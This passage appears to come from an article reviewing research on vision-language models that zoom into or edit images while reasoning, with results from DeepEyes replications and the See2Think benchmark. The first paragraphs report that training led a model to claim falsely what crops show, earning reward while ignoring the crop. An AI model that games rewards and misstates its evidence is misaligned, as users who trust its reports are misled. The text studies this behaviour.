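These differences barely show up in accuracy. The false claims misstate what the crop shows and would mislead a user who took it as proof. They aren't quite hallucinated details, because the object is elsewhere in the full photo, which the model also has. But a model with this habit could also zoom in on the chopping board and report a knife because it was looking for one.

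Training can create the habit. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's rate of false claims rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They suggest that many training questions didn't require zooming, so the model could earn the reward while ignoring the crop.

To fix this, they train on questions that the current model answers more accurately when it also receives the correct crop. Training begins with 1,000 worked examples, some of which show what to do after a zoom misses its target. They also add questions made unanswerable by hiding the relevant region. Without these questions, the score on HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark, fell from 70.7% to 31.7%, but accuracy on V* fell by less than a point. The comparison doesn't include the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the hallucination tests, so it doesn't establish that a model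 that zooms invents less than one that doesn't.

### Commercial models

Closed models don't allow this kind of intervention. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by running the visual steps outside the model. The model requests an action, such as marking an object, drawing a line or zooming in, and a separate program edits the image and returns it. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,200 problems.

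| Model | Reasoning in text | Actions planned but not carried out | Edited image returned | Wrong image returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did best with the edited images, scoring just 0.3 points higher than with reasoning in text. The effect varied with the kind of problem. GPT-5.5's score fell from 81% to 46% on geometry but rose from 59% to 68% on the attributes of objects in 3D scenes.

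The models nearly always requested a relevant action, but the editing program's images scored only about 0.6 out of 1 for carrying out the request faithfully. The result is therefore a poor guide to plain cropping, which copies part of the picture and can't add false details.

The models did depend on the images they got back. Wrong images changed the meaning of between 33% and 54% of answers, though some answers would have changed on a second run anyway. In 3D scenes, wrong images lowered accuracy by more than ten points on average. Yan and colleagues measured accuracy and reliance on the images, but didn't count invented details.

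Their test set also leaves out the cases where describing first works best. Before testing, they had a model caption each image given the question, then removed every problem that a text-only model solved from the caption in at least three of five tries.
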